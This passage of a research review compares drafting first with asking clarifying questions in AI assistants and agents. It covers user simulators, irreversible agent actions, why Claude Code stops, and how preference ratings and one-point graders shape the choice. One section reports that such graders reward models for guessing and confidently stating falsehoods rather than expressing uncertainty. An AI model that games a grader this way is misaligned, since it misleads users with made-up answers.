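Later work supports this explanation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the experiment on maths problems but removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation, leaving only the user's messages. It reports that performance partly recovered, and that the earlier replies had often distracted or confused the models. This suggests that a user can recover from a bad start by beginning a new conversation with everything they have said in one message.

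The remedy suits maths better than writing. A wrong solution to a maths problem is worthless, but the user may want to keep most of a toast and change one joke. If the assistant can't see its earlier draft, it will lose the good parts too.

Newer models still have this problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that different kinds of model, including a DeepSeek model that reasons step by step, do much worse when instructions arrive piecemeal than when they arrive complete. Its solution is a second program that rewrites the conversation as one explicit instruction before the model answers. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training can largely close the gap, but it tested five models on about 100 instructions per task, so the size of the improvement is still somewhat uncertain.

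The simulated users in these experiments added details bit by bit, so the results don't show that every correction will fail. In the Microsoft test, the simulated user said exactly what was wrong, and GPT-5.4 was at least as accurate answering first as asking first on AmbigQA and Ambrosia, and about as accurate on charts. Those conversations were also short, at about two turns. A wrong first draft therefore probably does the most lasting damage when users reveal what they want slowly and don't say which parts of the draft to abandon.

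### Simulated users who know what they want

Nearly all these results depend on user simulators, and the choice of simulator can change the result. Dutta and colleagues compared their simulator with a more typical one, in which a language model plays the user from a written description. GPT-5.4 was the assistant throughout. With the typical design, its accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played the user but only 45% when Phi-4, a weaker model, did. With their own design, which restricts the user to the list of preferences, its accuracy was 62% with either model.

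*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) examined 52 conversations in which small language models played customers and found that the models sometimes stopped following their assigned goals. An assistant might then lose marks for doing what the simulated customer asked.

Some simulated users are instructed to wait for questions, which favors assistants that ask them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the simulated user to begin with vague or incomplete demands. The prompt adds, "Let the AI ask for clarification rather than providing everything upfront."

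The simulated users in the Microsoft test, RegretBench, the REVOIR experiments and the test by Zhang and colleagues all have a complete goal from the start. Real people may not have decided what they want, so these tests probably overstate the value of asking questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can emerge or change during a conversation and that their test doesn't capture this.

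That is an inference, though, because a complete goal also makes corrections easier. The simulated user notices every mistake in a draft and never comes to like a feature just because the draft contained it. If real people overlook mistakes or are influenced by the draft, the tests overstate the value of drafts too. The assumption probably favors questions more, since people can often react to an example when they can't describe what they want, but no experiment has measured both effects together.

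Kim and colleagues come closest to testing the assumption, because their simulated users have to discover their wishes during the conversation. They gave two small models the same prompt to help users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. On all three tasks, it uncovered fewer wishes than it did without the prompt, and its score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. A version of Llama that other researchers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions also did worse than ordinary Llama on every task.

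This result supports the idea that questions are less useful when users haven't formed their goals, but it is partly circular. Kim and colleagues designed their simulated users to be unable to answer questions like "What tone?", while the other researchers designed theirs to know the answers. The result also doesn't cleanly compare drafts with questions, because the most successful models alternated between offering options and developing a single draft. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) goes further by turning fixed tasks into conversations in which users revise what they want.

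Checks with real people are still small. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read conversations as if they were the user and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The participants agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. They were more forgiving than the simulator, but they also missed errors, since some of those 10 answers addressed a different question from the one the user had in mind. Real users would therefore make fewer corrections than the test assumes, and some would leave with a wrong answer.

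Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Of those who used the version trained to help people discover what they want, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for the version given only the prompt. With about 25 people per version, the gap between the top two is one person. Some users of the prompted version liked how its options gave them ideas, while others complained that it wasted time before starting. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real change of mind, so failing to simulate people who reverse their preferences may be a smaller problem than failing to simulate people who haven't formed them yet.

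## What if a full attempt is slow, costly or irreversible?

Drafting first suits a wedding toast because a wrong toast wastes a couple of minutes and changes nothing outside the conversation. Mistakes by AI agents, which are language models that can run code, edit files and send messages, often take longer to fix or can't be undone. An agent might spend a day building the wrong program or delete the wrong customer records in a second. In most such cases, it can do the safe part of the work, show the user something small, and ask about whatever is still unclear, instead of making a full attempt or only asking a question.

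### Three separate costs

An attempt can use up computing power and waiting time, it can take the user time to review, and it can have effects that nobody can undo. These costs don't rise together:

| Attempt | Computing and waiting | User's time to review | Effects that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wedding toast | Seconds | Two minutes | None until someone reads it out |
| A day's work on a program | Hours | An hour or more | None if the agent works on a copy |
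| Deleting old records from a database | Seconds | Seconds to read the command, far longer to check which records it covers | Lost records, unless there is a backup |
| An email to a customer | Seconds | Under a minute | The customer has read it |

A smaller attempt takes less computing, less waiting and less reviewing. A faster model can shorten the wait, but it leaves the user just as much to review. Neither helps when the last step is irreversible, such as sending an email, so the agent has to get the user's agreement before taking that step.

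In the toast model, a longer wait or review raises r, and irreversible effects raise the harm term h. Suppose a wrong program wastes an hour of the user's time, compared with two and a half minutes for a wrong toast. A half-minute question is worth asking unless the agent is more than 99% sure, up from 80% for the toast. This somewhat overstates the case for asking, because correcting a program usually leaves most of the work intact.

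Whether an action is reversible depends on the set-up as well as the action. Programmers routinely work on a separate copy of the code and merge it into the original only after a review. A backup makes a deletion recoverable, though restoring it may erase whatever colleagues have entered since the backup was made.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude appeared to be irreversible. This is a share of actions, not tasks. If an agent took 124 reversible steps to prepare an email and then sent it, only 0.8% of its actions would be irreversible, but the email could not be unsent. Still, the agent could do almost all of the work before it needed anyone's permission.

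### Coding agents that know half the story

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, measured how much an agent loses when a request leaves out details, and how much it regains by asking. The study is also known as Ambig-SWE, from the title of a later version. It used 500 real reports of problems in Python projects. GPT-4o condensed each report into a vague summary, under instructions to leave out what a programmer would need. The agents then worked under three conditions:

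- In the full condition, the agent had the original report and couldn't ask anything.
- In the hidden condition, it had only the summary and couldn't ask anything.
- In the interaction condition, it had the summary and had to question a simulated user, who knew the original report, in up to three exchanges.

A problem counted as solved if the agent's code passed the project's tests. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved roughly 15% of the problems with the summary alone, 26.8% after asking questions and roughly 34% with the full report. Its rate after asking was nearly 80% of its full-report rate. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% after asking, also about 80% of its full-report rate. Two weaker models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 59% and 54% of their full-report rates.

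The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned asking. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full report or a summary and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly decided whether to ask 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at any level of encouragement, while Llama asked questions about more than 90% of the full reports whenever the instructions went beyond neutral wording.

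Newer models solve more problems but still solve far fewer when details are missing. *Ask or Assume* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar set of vague reports. A single agent solved 61.2% of them, and a system in which one agent looked for missing details while another wrote the code solved 69.4%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, moved on to whole projects. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client for as long as it liked, but then had to build the software without further contact. Two models also worked without any client contact, and with the complete requirements from the start:

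| Tasks passed | No contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the study, passed 67% of the tasks after asking. GPT-5.6 Luna's unaided pass rate of 6% probably makes its work look worse than it was. A task passed only if every test passed, and the tests relied on details, such as the exact form of the output, that the agent often had to get from the client.

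Together these studies are strong evidence that an agent shouldn't guess its way through a large, vague job and then hand over the result as final. They don't show that asking is better than drafting, because no agent in them could show the client a first version and then fix it. The simulated users also had complete requirements from the start. Real clients on Upwork often added requirements after the initial request. When they did, an average of 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. Some of the rest may have occurred to clients only when they saw work in progress, and an interview before the work began would have missed those.

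### When to ask during a long task

An agent can't always tell what is missing until it has looked around. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses coding and database tasks with three to five gaps each. One task asks how many "quick" pit stops there were in some motor races, and the agent can find out that "quick" is undefined only by looking in the database. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

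The four models in the study did badly even when they could explore. Given three attempts at each task, they completed 75% to 89% when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that no agent could fill by guessing, so missing information should lower performance less in ordinary work.

Waiting to ask is also risky, because the agent may build on a wrong assumption in the meantime. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from a task and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. For short tool-using tasks, they measured the share in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent didn't know exactly what to deliver, and a missing input means it didn't know which data to use.

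| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% of the work no longer helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action.

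An answer can still help late in a task. In Gulati and colleagues' code repair results, agents that learned of a missing rule after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned of it. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that any answer in the second half of a task is worse than none. Some of the averages also rest on very few tasks.

When the researchers let the models decide when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking that far into a session is too late when the goal is missing.

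The two findings are compatible if the agent reads before it builds. Looking through a database or a codebase takes little time and changes nothing, so the agent can find out what information is missing and ask for it before committing to an approach. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models tended to search the code first and then ask roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked six straight away, including some about things it could have looked up. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained almost as much information as Qwen.

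### What makes Claude Code stop

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows what happens outside tests. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and uses Claude to classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. These were the common reasons for stopping:

- 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches.
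- 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results.
- 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.
- 12% were to request passwords or other access.
- 11% were to get approval before an action.

Claude Code stopped to offer options almost three times as often as it stopped to ask what a request meant. An option such as "I could fix this function or replace the whole module" is already a small draft, because the agent has read the code and worked out what could be done.

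Claude Code asks more as tasks get harder. Accounts of Anthropic's study differ because Anthropic uses "more than twice as often" for two comparisons. In the body of the article, it reports that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In its summary, which CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, reposted, Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks Claude stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it. The software company Cosmic gives the figures for the second comparison as 16.4% of turns for Claude and 7.1% for users.

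None of this shows that the questions were good. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may prompt some of the stops. The most common reason people interrupted Claude (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that Claude had often carried on when a question would have helped.

Most agent work is still brief. In the study, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. A wrong attempt at a typical turn therefore wastes little time, so a rule designed for day-long projects would make the assistant ask far too many questions.

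### How people brief an AI for a long project

People who expect an agent to start work without checking with them try to prevent it by writing longer instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to choose a project that would take a few months and describe it twice, once for an AI and once for a human colleague, with 20 minutes for each brief. The briefs averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

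The colleague got a purpose and room to decide how to pursue it, which the researchers compare to a compass, while the AI got "railway tracks", meaning lists of outputs, approved sources and conditions for stopping. One designer required the AI to report daily on what it had learned and whether its thinking had changed, because otherwise it would "steamroll right ahead". An engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

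The participants didn't enjoy writing this way. Several wanted an AI that would question the plan before starting, and one pointed out that people often don't know clearly what they want at that stage. Their brief can't include preferences they haven't formed yet, even if it is 346 words long.

All 16 worked at Google, where the study's authors also work, and had a lot of experience with AI tools. No AI carried out the briefs, so the study shows what experienced users believe an AI needs, and they may be wrong about that. Petridis and colleagues make three proposals, using a literature review as their example:

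- The AI could produce a rough draft, such as a list of themes to check the scope, or one finished paragraph to check the depth and tone.
- It could do a test run, which takes a few papers through every stage of the review. This might reveal that the AI can't open an important library of papers, or that it skips a step the user cares about.
- It could agree in advance on when to check in, for instance at a milestone or when it doesn't know whether to include unpublished papers. While it waits for an answer, it could outline the review both with and without them.

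They say they haven't built or tested any of these proposals. The proposals are plausible because the user has to recognise a problem instead of predicting it, which is also the reason to show someone a draft toast. But it is still unknown whether a paragraph or a test run predicts the finished work well enough to be worth reviewing.

### Smaller things to show first

An agent can show a piece of the work in several forms, and each of them exposes different mistakes:

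| What the agent shows | Mistakes it exposes | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan of the steps | A wrong approach or a missing step | Poor quality in the result |
| An outline of the result | Wrong scope or order | Wrong tone or detail |
| A finished sample | Wrong tone, depth or format | Problems in the parts it leaves out |
| A dry run, which lists the changes without making them | Changes to the wrong files or records | Side effects that the list doesn't mention |
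| A test case, which gives one input and the result it should produce | A misunderstood rule | Rules that the case doesn't involve |

Researchers have tested TiCoder, a Microsoft Research system that has a language model write several versions of a program and several test cases, then asks the user whether a test case is right. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. If the user rejects a test case whose expected result contains duplicates, TiCoder discards every version of the program that keeps them.

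TiCoder picks a test case by running each candidate on all five versions of the program and counting how many pass and how many fail. The score is the smaller count divided by the larger. A test case that all five versions pass scores 0, because the user's answer wouldn't distinguish between them. One that splits them two to three scores 0.67, and either answer eliminates at least two versions. The user reads only one line, although the system has already drafted five programs.

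*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 programmers from industry and universities. For each of three short functions, participants had to say which of the AI's programs was correct, if any. They used a different version of the assistant for each function. One version showed five programs immediately. Another first had participants approve or reject two test cases, and the third first had them fill in the results of two test cases. Both then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

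| | No test cases | Approve or reject | Fill in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Approving test cases more than doubled the rate of correct judgements, and both kinds of test case reduced mental load. The gain in accuracy from filling in results could be due to chance, as could the differences in time. Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs left to compare. The participants were also judging functions the researchers had specified, rather than working out what they themselves wanted.

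One function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test case with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Here, people did better reacting to a draft than answering a question. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that if the assistant had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. A wrong reply makes the system discard the correct program, so users need to be able to skip a test case they aren't sure about.

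### Does approving a plan help?

Plans are the most familiar kind of preview for agents. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* describes a mode in which the agent plans before it acts. The agent also asks for permission before it edits files or runs commands, though users can switch to automatic approval.

The evidence that people are good at checking plans is weak. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people who used a language model agent as a daily assistant and could take part in planning, execution, or both. When the agent's plan was good, their involvement in planning could make it worse. When the plan was poor, they tended to trust it anyway. Involvement during execution was more useful, and led to the most accurate execution on most tasks after the researchers controlled for plan quality.

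A likely reason is that people have to imagine a plan's consequences. A user might approve "Remove outdated files" without realising that it covers last year's contracts. A dry run lists the files, so the user can spot the contracts.

Claude Code's users also move from approving actions to watching the agent work as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. In effect, they let the agent draft first and correct it as they go. This works for code, which people can test and change back, but not for a deletion that finishes in a second. An agent should therefore ask for approval only before actions like that, because people will probably stop reading the requests if it also asks before every harmless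 step.

### Cleaning up a shared folder

Suppose someone asks an agent to "clean up" a team's shared folder. They might want it to delete duplicates, archive old files, rename files or sort them into subfolders. If the agent picks one and starts, it may delete something a colleague needs. If it asks "What do you mean by clean up?", the user will probably say "just tidy it", because they don't know what is in the folder either.

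The agent can start with work that changes nothing. It lists the files, compares their contents to find exact copies, and checks when people last opened them. It then shows a preview with one question:

> I haven't changed anything yet. The folder has 412 files. I suggest moving 63 exact duplicates and 18 empty files to a folder called "To delete", and sorting another 241 into subfolders by project. I've attached the full list. The other 90 are contracts that nobody has opened since 2023. Should I archive those, or does someone still need them where they are?

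The user can judge four groups in under a minute, while checking 412 files would take an afternoon. The agent asks about the contracts because it can't tell from the files whether anyone still relies on them, and because a mistake there would do the most damage. It doesn't ask what to call the subfolders, since the user can see the names in the list and change them later. If the user approves the rest and ignores the question, the agent leaves the contracts alone.

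Moving files is safer than deleting them, but it can break links in other people's documents. The agent could therefore sort one project first and wait to see whether anyone complains. It should also skip any file that someone has edited since the preview, and record where each file came from so that it can put everything back. Emptying "To delete" is the only step it can't reverse, so it should ask again before doing that, perhaps a month later, when the user's colleagues have had time to notice missing files.

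## Which strategy do reward signals favour?

Ordinary ratings favour drafting first, because a rater who compares single replies sees all the benefits of a draft but only the drawbacks of a question. Developers can instead reward a model for how the whole conversation turns out. This makes the comparison fairer to questions, but some versions also teach the model to ask about things that were already clear.

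### How the better reply loses the vote

Suppose 100 raters each compare two replies to a request for a wedding toast. One is a finished, light-hearted toast, and the other is the question "Would you like it funny or solemn?" Each rater imagines giving the toast themselves, and 70 want it light-hearted while 30 want it solemn.

The 70 choose the toast because it is what they wanted. The other 30 must choose between a toast in the wrong tone and no toast. If they split evenly, the toast wins 85 votes to 15.

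Now let the conversations continue, with the times from the toast model (two minutes for a draft, half a minute for an answer or a correction):

| | Toast | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from raters who see only the first reply | 85 | 15 |
| People who get the right tone if nobody can correct the draft | 70 | 100 |
| Average time if people can correct it | 2.75 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The question leads to a better result with or without corrections, and it still loses the vote.

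A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on votes that favour the toast 85 to 15 would score it ln(85/15), or about 1.7 points, above the question. Training on that reward pushes the assistant towards writing the toast on every request like this one, including those from people who want a solemn toast, because nothing in the request identifies them. The assistant could end up almost never asking, even though 15% of raters preferred the question.

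The better strategy sometimes wins the vote. If 90 raters wanted a light toast, the draft would win by 95 to 5, and drafting would also be quicker than asking (2.25 minutes against 2.5). But the draft also wins when asking is the better strategy.

The way companies collect preference data adds to the problem. Lambert notes that when raters judge every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the reply they chose. If they choose the toast, the data doesn't include the conversation that would have followed the question. Lambert also lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the request should rate the replies. A rater working on a stranger's request has no wishes of their own about the toast for the assistant to discover, so a question about tone can only look like a delay.

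### Rating the final answer instead

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed that raters answer the question, read what the model writes next, and only then judge. They designed the method for people but tested it with simulated users, each of whom had a different answer in mind to the same factual question. It works in four steps:

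1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each question, and the model gives that user a final answer.
3. A question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share of users it was right for.
4. The higher score wins, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

This method scores the question about the toast at 100% and the draft at 70%, so it favours the question. If everyone wanted a light toast, both would score 100% and the tie-break would favour the draft. The method penalises asking only through this tie-break, so it would favour the question even if only one user in 100 wanted a solemn toast. In the toast model, asking isn't worthwhile until one user in five wants one.

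The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to ask questions, then compared ways of improving those questions. They scored how well the final answers matched the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 31.5 before any preference training, 30.9 after training with a reward model built from single-reply ratings, and 36.5 after training on final answers. Single-reply ratings did raise Llama 2's score, from 25.9 to 28.3, but training on final answers raised it to 32.8.

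Those versions asked a question every time. When the researchers let Llama 2 choose whether to ask, its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than random choice (52.1%). The training therefore taught the models much more about what to ask than about when to ask.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each question, so asking raises the reward only if it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, an assistant should ask about the toast when 70% of users want it light, because asking raises accuracy by 0.3. It should draft when 90% do. The break-even point is 80%, as in the toast model. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and the right value depends on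 how long drafts take to read and how much the user minds being asked.

### What preference training did to questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of ratings in what models write. They took conversations in which a person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charitable donation. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

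On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of messages and a clarifying question in 3%. GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 11% and never asked a clarifying question.

To find the cause, the researchers trained another model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested ten saved versions from each. Training on example replies did not detectably change how closely the timing of the model's questions and acknowledgements matched people's. Preference training made the match steadily worse. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those preferences came from an AI grader, so AI graders can have the same bias as the raters in the toast example.

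The experiment is weaker evidence that preference training removes clarifying questions, because they were rare to begin with and stayed below 1% of messages throughout. In emotional support, follow-up questions fell from 20% of Mistral's messages to 16% after training, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%.

The tests by Zhang, Bao and colleagues showed that newer models still rarely ask questions. Ratings may not be the only reason, since OpenAI also instructs its models to attempt most tasks before asking. Researchers have begun to test whether models ask at the right moments. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) provides 1,740 tasks for this. About a quarter of them call for no question or similar move, which should reveal models that ask whether or not they need to.

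### Raters who read the request differently

Raters can also disagree because a request is underspecified. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two large sets of preference data in which several people had judged each pair of replies. The raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other. The researchers attributed about a fifth of a sample of these disagreements at least partly to an underspecified request. For example, one user asked the assistant to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database program. The two replies interpreted this in different but reasonable ways. One described such a server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line and waited for input.

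Disagreement among raters over which of two replies is better suggests that a question might have helped, but ordinary reward models mostly fail to capture it because developers often train them on the majority's choice. One such model scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when the raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. A language model trained on these scores learns to follow the more popular reading of a request almost as firmly as if it were the only one.

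Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict how much raters' opinions would vary. These models were not very reliable at identifying pairs on which people strongly disagreed, scoring between 0.58 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A developer could use such predictions to decide when an assistant should ask. But raters disagreed about length more often than about what the request meant, and asking about length would seldom be worth interrupting the user.

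AI graders seem to mark questions down too. When the researchers had a language model score replies to underspecified requests out of 10, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In a separate test built from real users' requests, they found six comparisons in which one model asked for clarification, and that model lost five. Six cases are too few to prove much, but the result is what we would expect from a grader that reads only one reply.

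### Do raters have a preference to report?

Raters don't always agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in which the same person had rated very similar material twice on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in a set of ratings of chatbot replies, and in 36% in a set of ratings of how harmful requests were. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

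The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that the person had no real opinion to report in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. For instance, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and then at 54, perhaps because they were thinking about balance the first time and evasiveness the second. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, they don't show how common either problem is among ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies can be easier than giving a score, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences.

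Their argument still matters for drafts and questions, because a rater may not want the toast until they read it. Psychologists have found that people often form preferences while choosing. A rater with no view on tone reads the light toast, finds it charming and prefers it to the question. The vote then shows that the toast was acceptable once seen, which may be all that matters for a user who is just as undecided but is misleading for one who wanted something solemn from the start.

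An experimenter could separate these cases by asking some raters to write down what they want before they see any replies, then showing half of them a light toast and half a solemn one. If raters chose the toast over the question just as often when its tone didn't match what they had written, their votes would mainly reflect how finished the toast looked.

### Graders that give nothing for a question

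In some training and testing, a program replaces the raters and awards one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why language models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

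Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A indicates when it is uncertain and never makes anything up, while Model B is similar but always guesses when uncertain. Model B scores higher because some of its guesses are right and expressing uncertainty earns no more than a wrong answer. They want to change how the main tests are scored, since a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

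Their paper concerns uncertainty about facts, but the arithmetic also applies to uncertainty about what the user wants. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. A clarifying question earns nothing from a grader that reads only the first reply, so guessing scores higher even when p is 0.01.

If the grader also deducts c points for a wrong answer, a guess earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is less than zero when p is below c/(1 + c). With a three-point deduction, the model should guess only if it is more than 75% sure. That would stop it from guessing the tone of the toast at 70%. But the grader would still score a question as if it ended the exchange, as "I don't know" usually does. A question can lead to a right answer on the next turn, and the grader has to read that turn to give credit for it.

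### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for what is likely to follow it. For every candidate reply, a user simulator and the model continue the conversation for a few turns, more than once if needed. The reward for the reply is the average score of the resulting conversations:

MR(m) = average of R(h + m + f)

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply and f is a possible continuation. The score R has three parts:

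R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score measures how well the conversation achieved the user's goal. The middle part deducts up to one point for length, at a rate set by λ. A language model supplies the last part, a score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

A simpler version of this reward gives one point for a toast in the right tone and deducts 0.1 for each minute of the user's time. When 70% of users want a light toast, drafting a light toast earns 0.725 on average and asking first earns 0.75. When 90% do, drafting earns 0.775 and asking still earns 0.75, so the reward now favours the better strategy in both cases.

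Wu and colleagues give a programming example in which reward signals rank two replies differently. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete function that also lowercases the text and drops common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the function. The task score was zero for both, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. A reward that took the next two or three turns into account was much higher for the question.

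In tests with simulated users, training Llama-3.1-8B in this way raised the share of coding tasks it solved from 9.3% to 13.0%, and the share of maths problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Prompting the original model to ask more questions raised its scores only to 11.0% in coding and 12.5% in maths.

In addition, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three versions. Those who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the ordinary one and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one. They rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information.

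However, every conversation had to last at least eight turns, so someone who wanted only a quick draft couldn't take it and leave. The study therefore provides little evidence about when a single draft would have been enough.

### Paying for information

Rewarding the final answer doesn't always teach a model to ask. If the model never asks during training, no question earns a reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with CIGAsk, a training method that adds two rewards to the score for the final answer.

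One is for what the user's reply contributes. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it. The information gain is

IG = log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it).

Suppose a user asks about a company's losses, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the assistant asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request, so the probability of the right figure doesn't change and the question gets no reward. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" gets the reply "2019". If that reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the reward is about 0.42.

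The other reward depends on when the model asks. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without each payment and tested it on questions about company accounts:

| Reward | Answer score, out of 1 | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
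|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. This bonus requires labels marking which requests are ambiguous, and few real requests have such labels. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

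The results also depend on which model simulates the user during training. The answer score was 0.795 with GPT-4o and 0.783 with Qwen2.5-7B, but it fell to 0.677 with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and the model trained with that simulator asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a manual check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7B simulator's reply fitted the user's intention in all eight, and the 3B simulator's in one. When asked which period was intended, the 3B simulator answered "Fiscal Year 2019", although the correct answer was the first quarter to the second. A good question then earned few points or even lost some, because the reply pointed to the wrong figure.

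### How training produces needless questions

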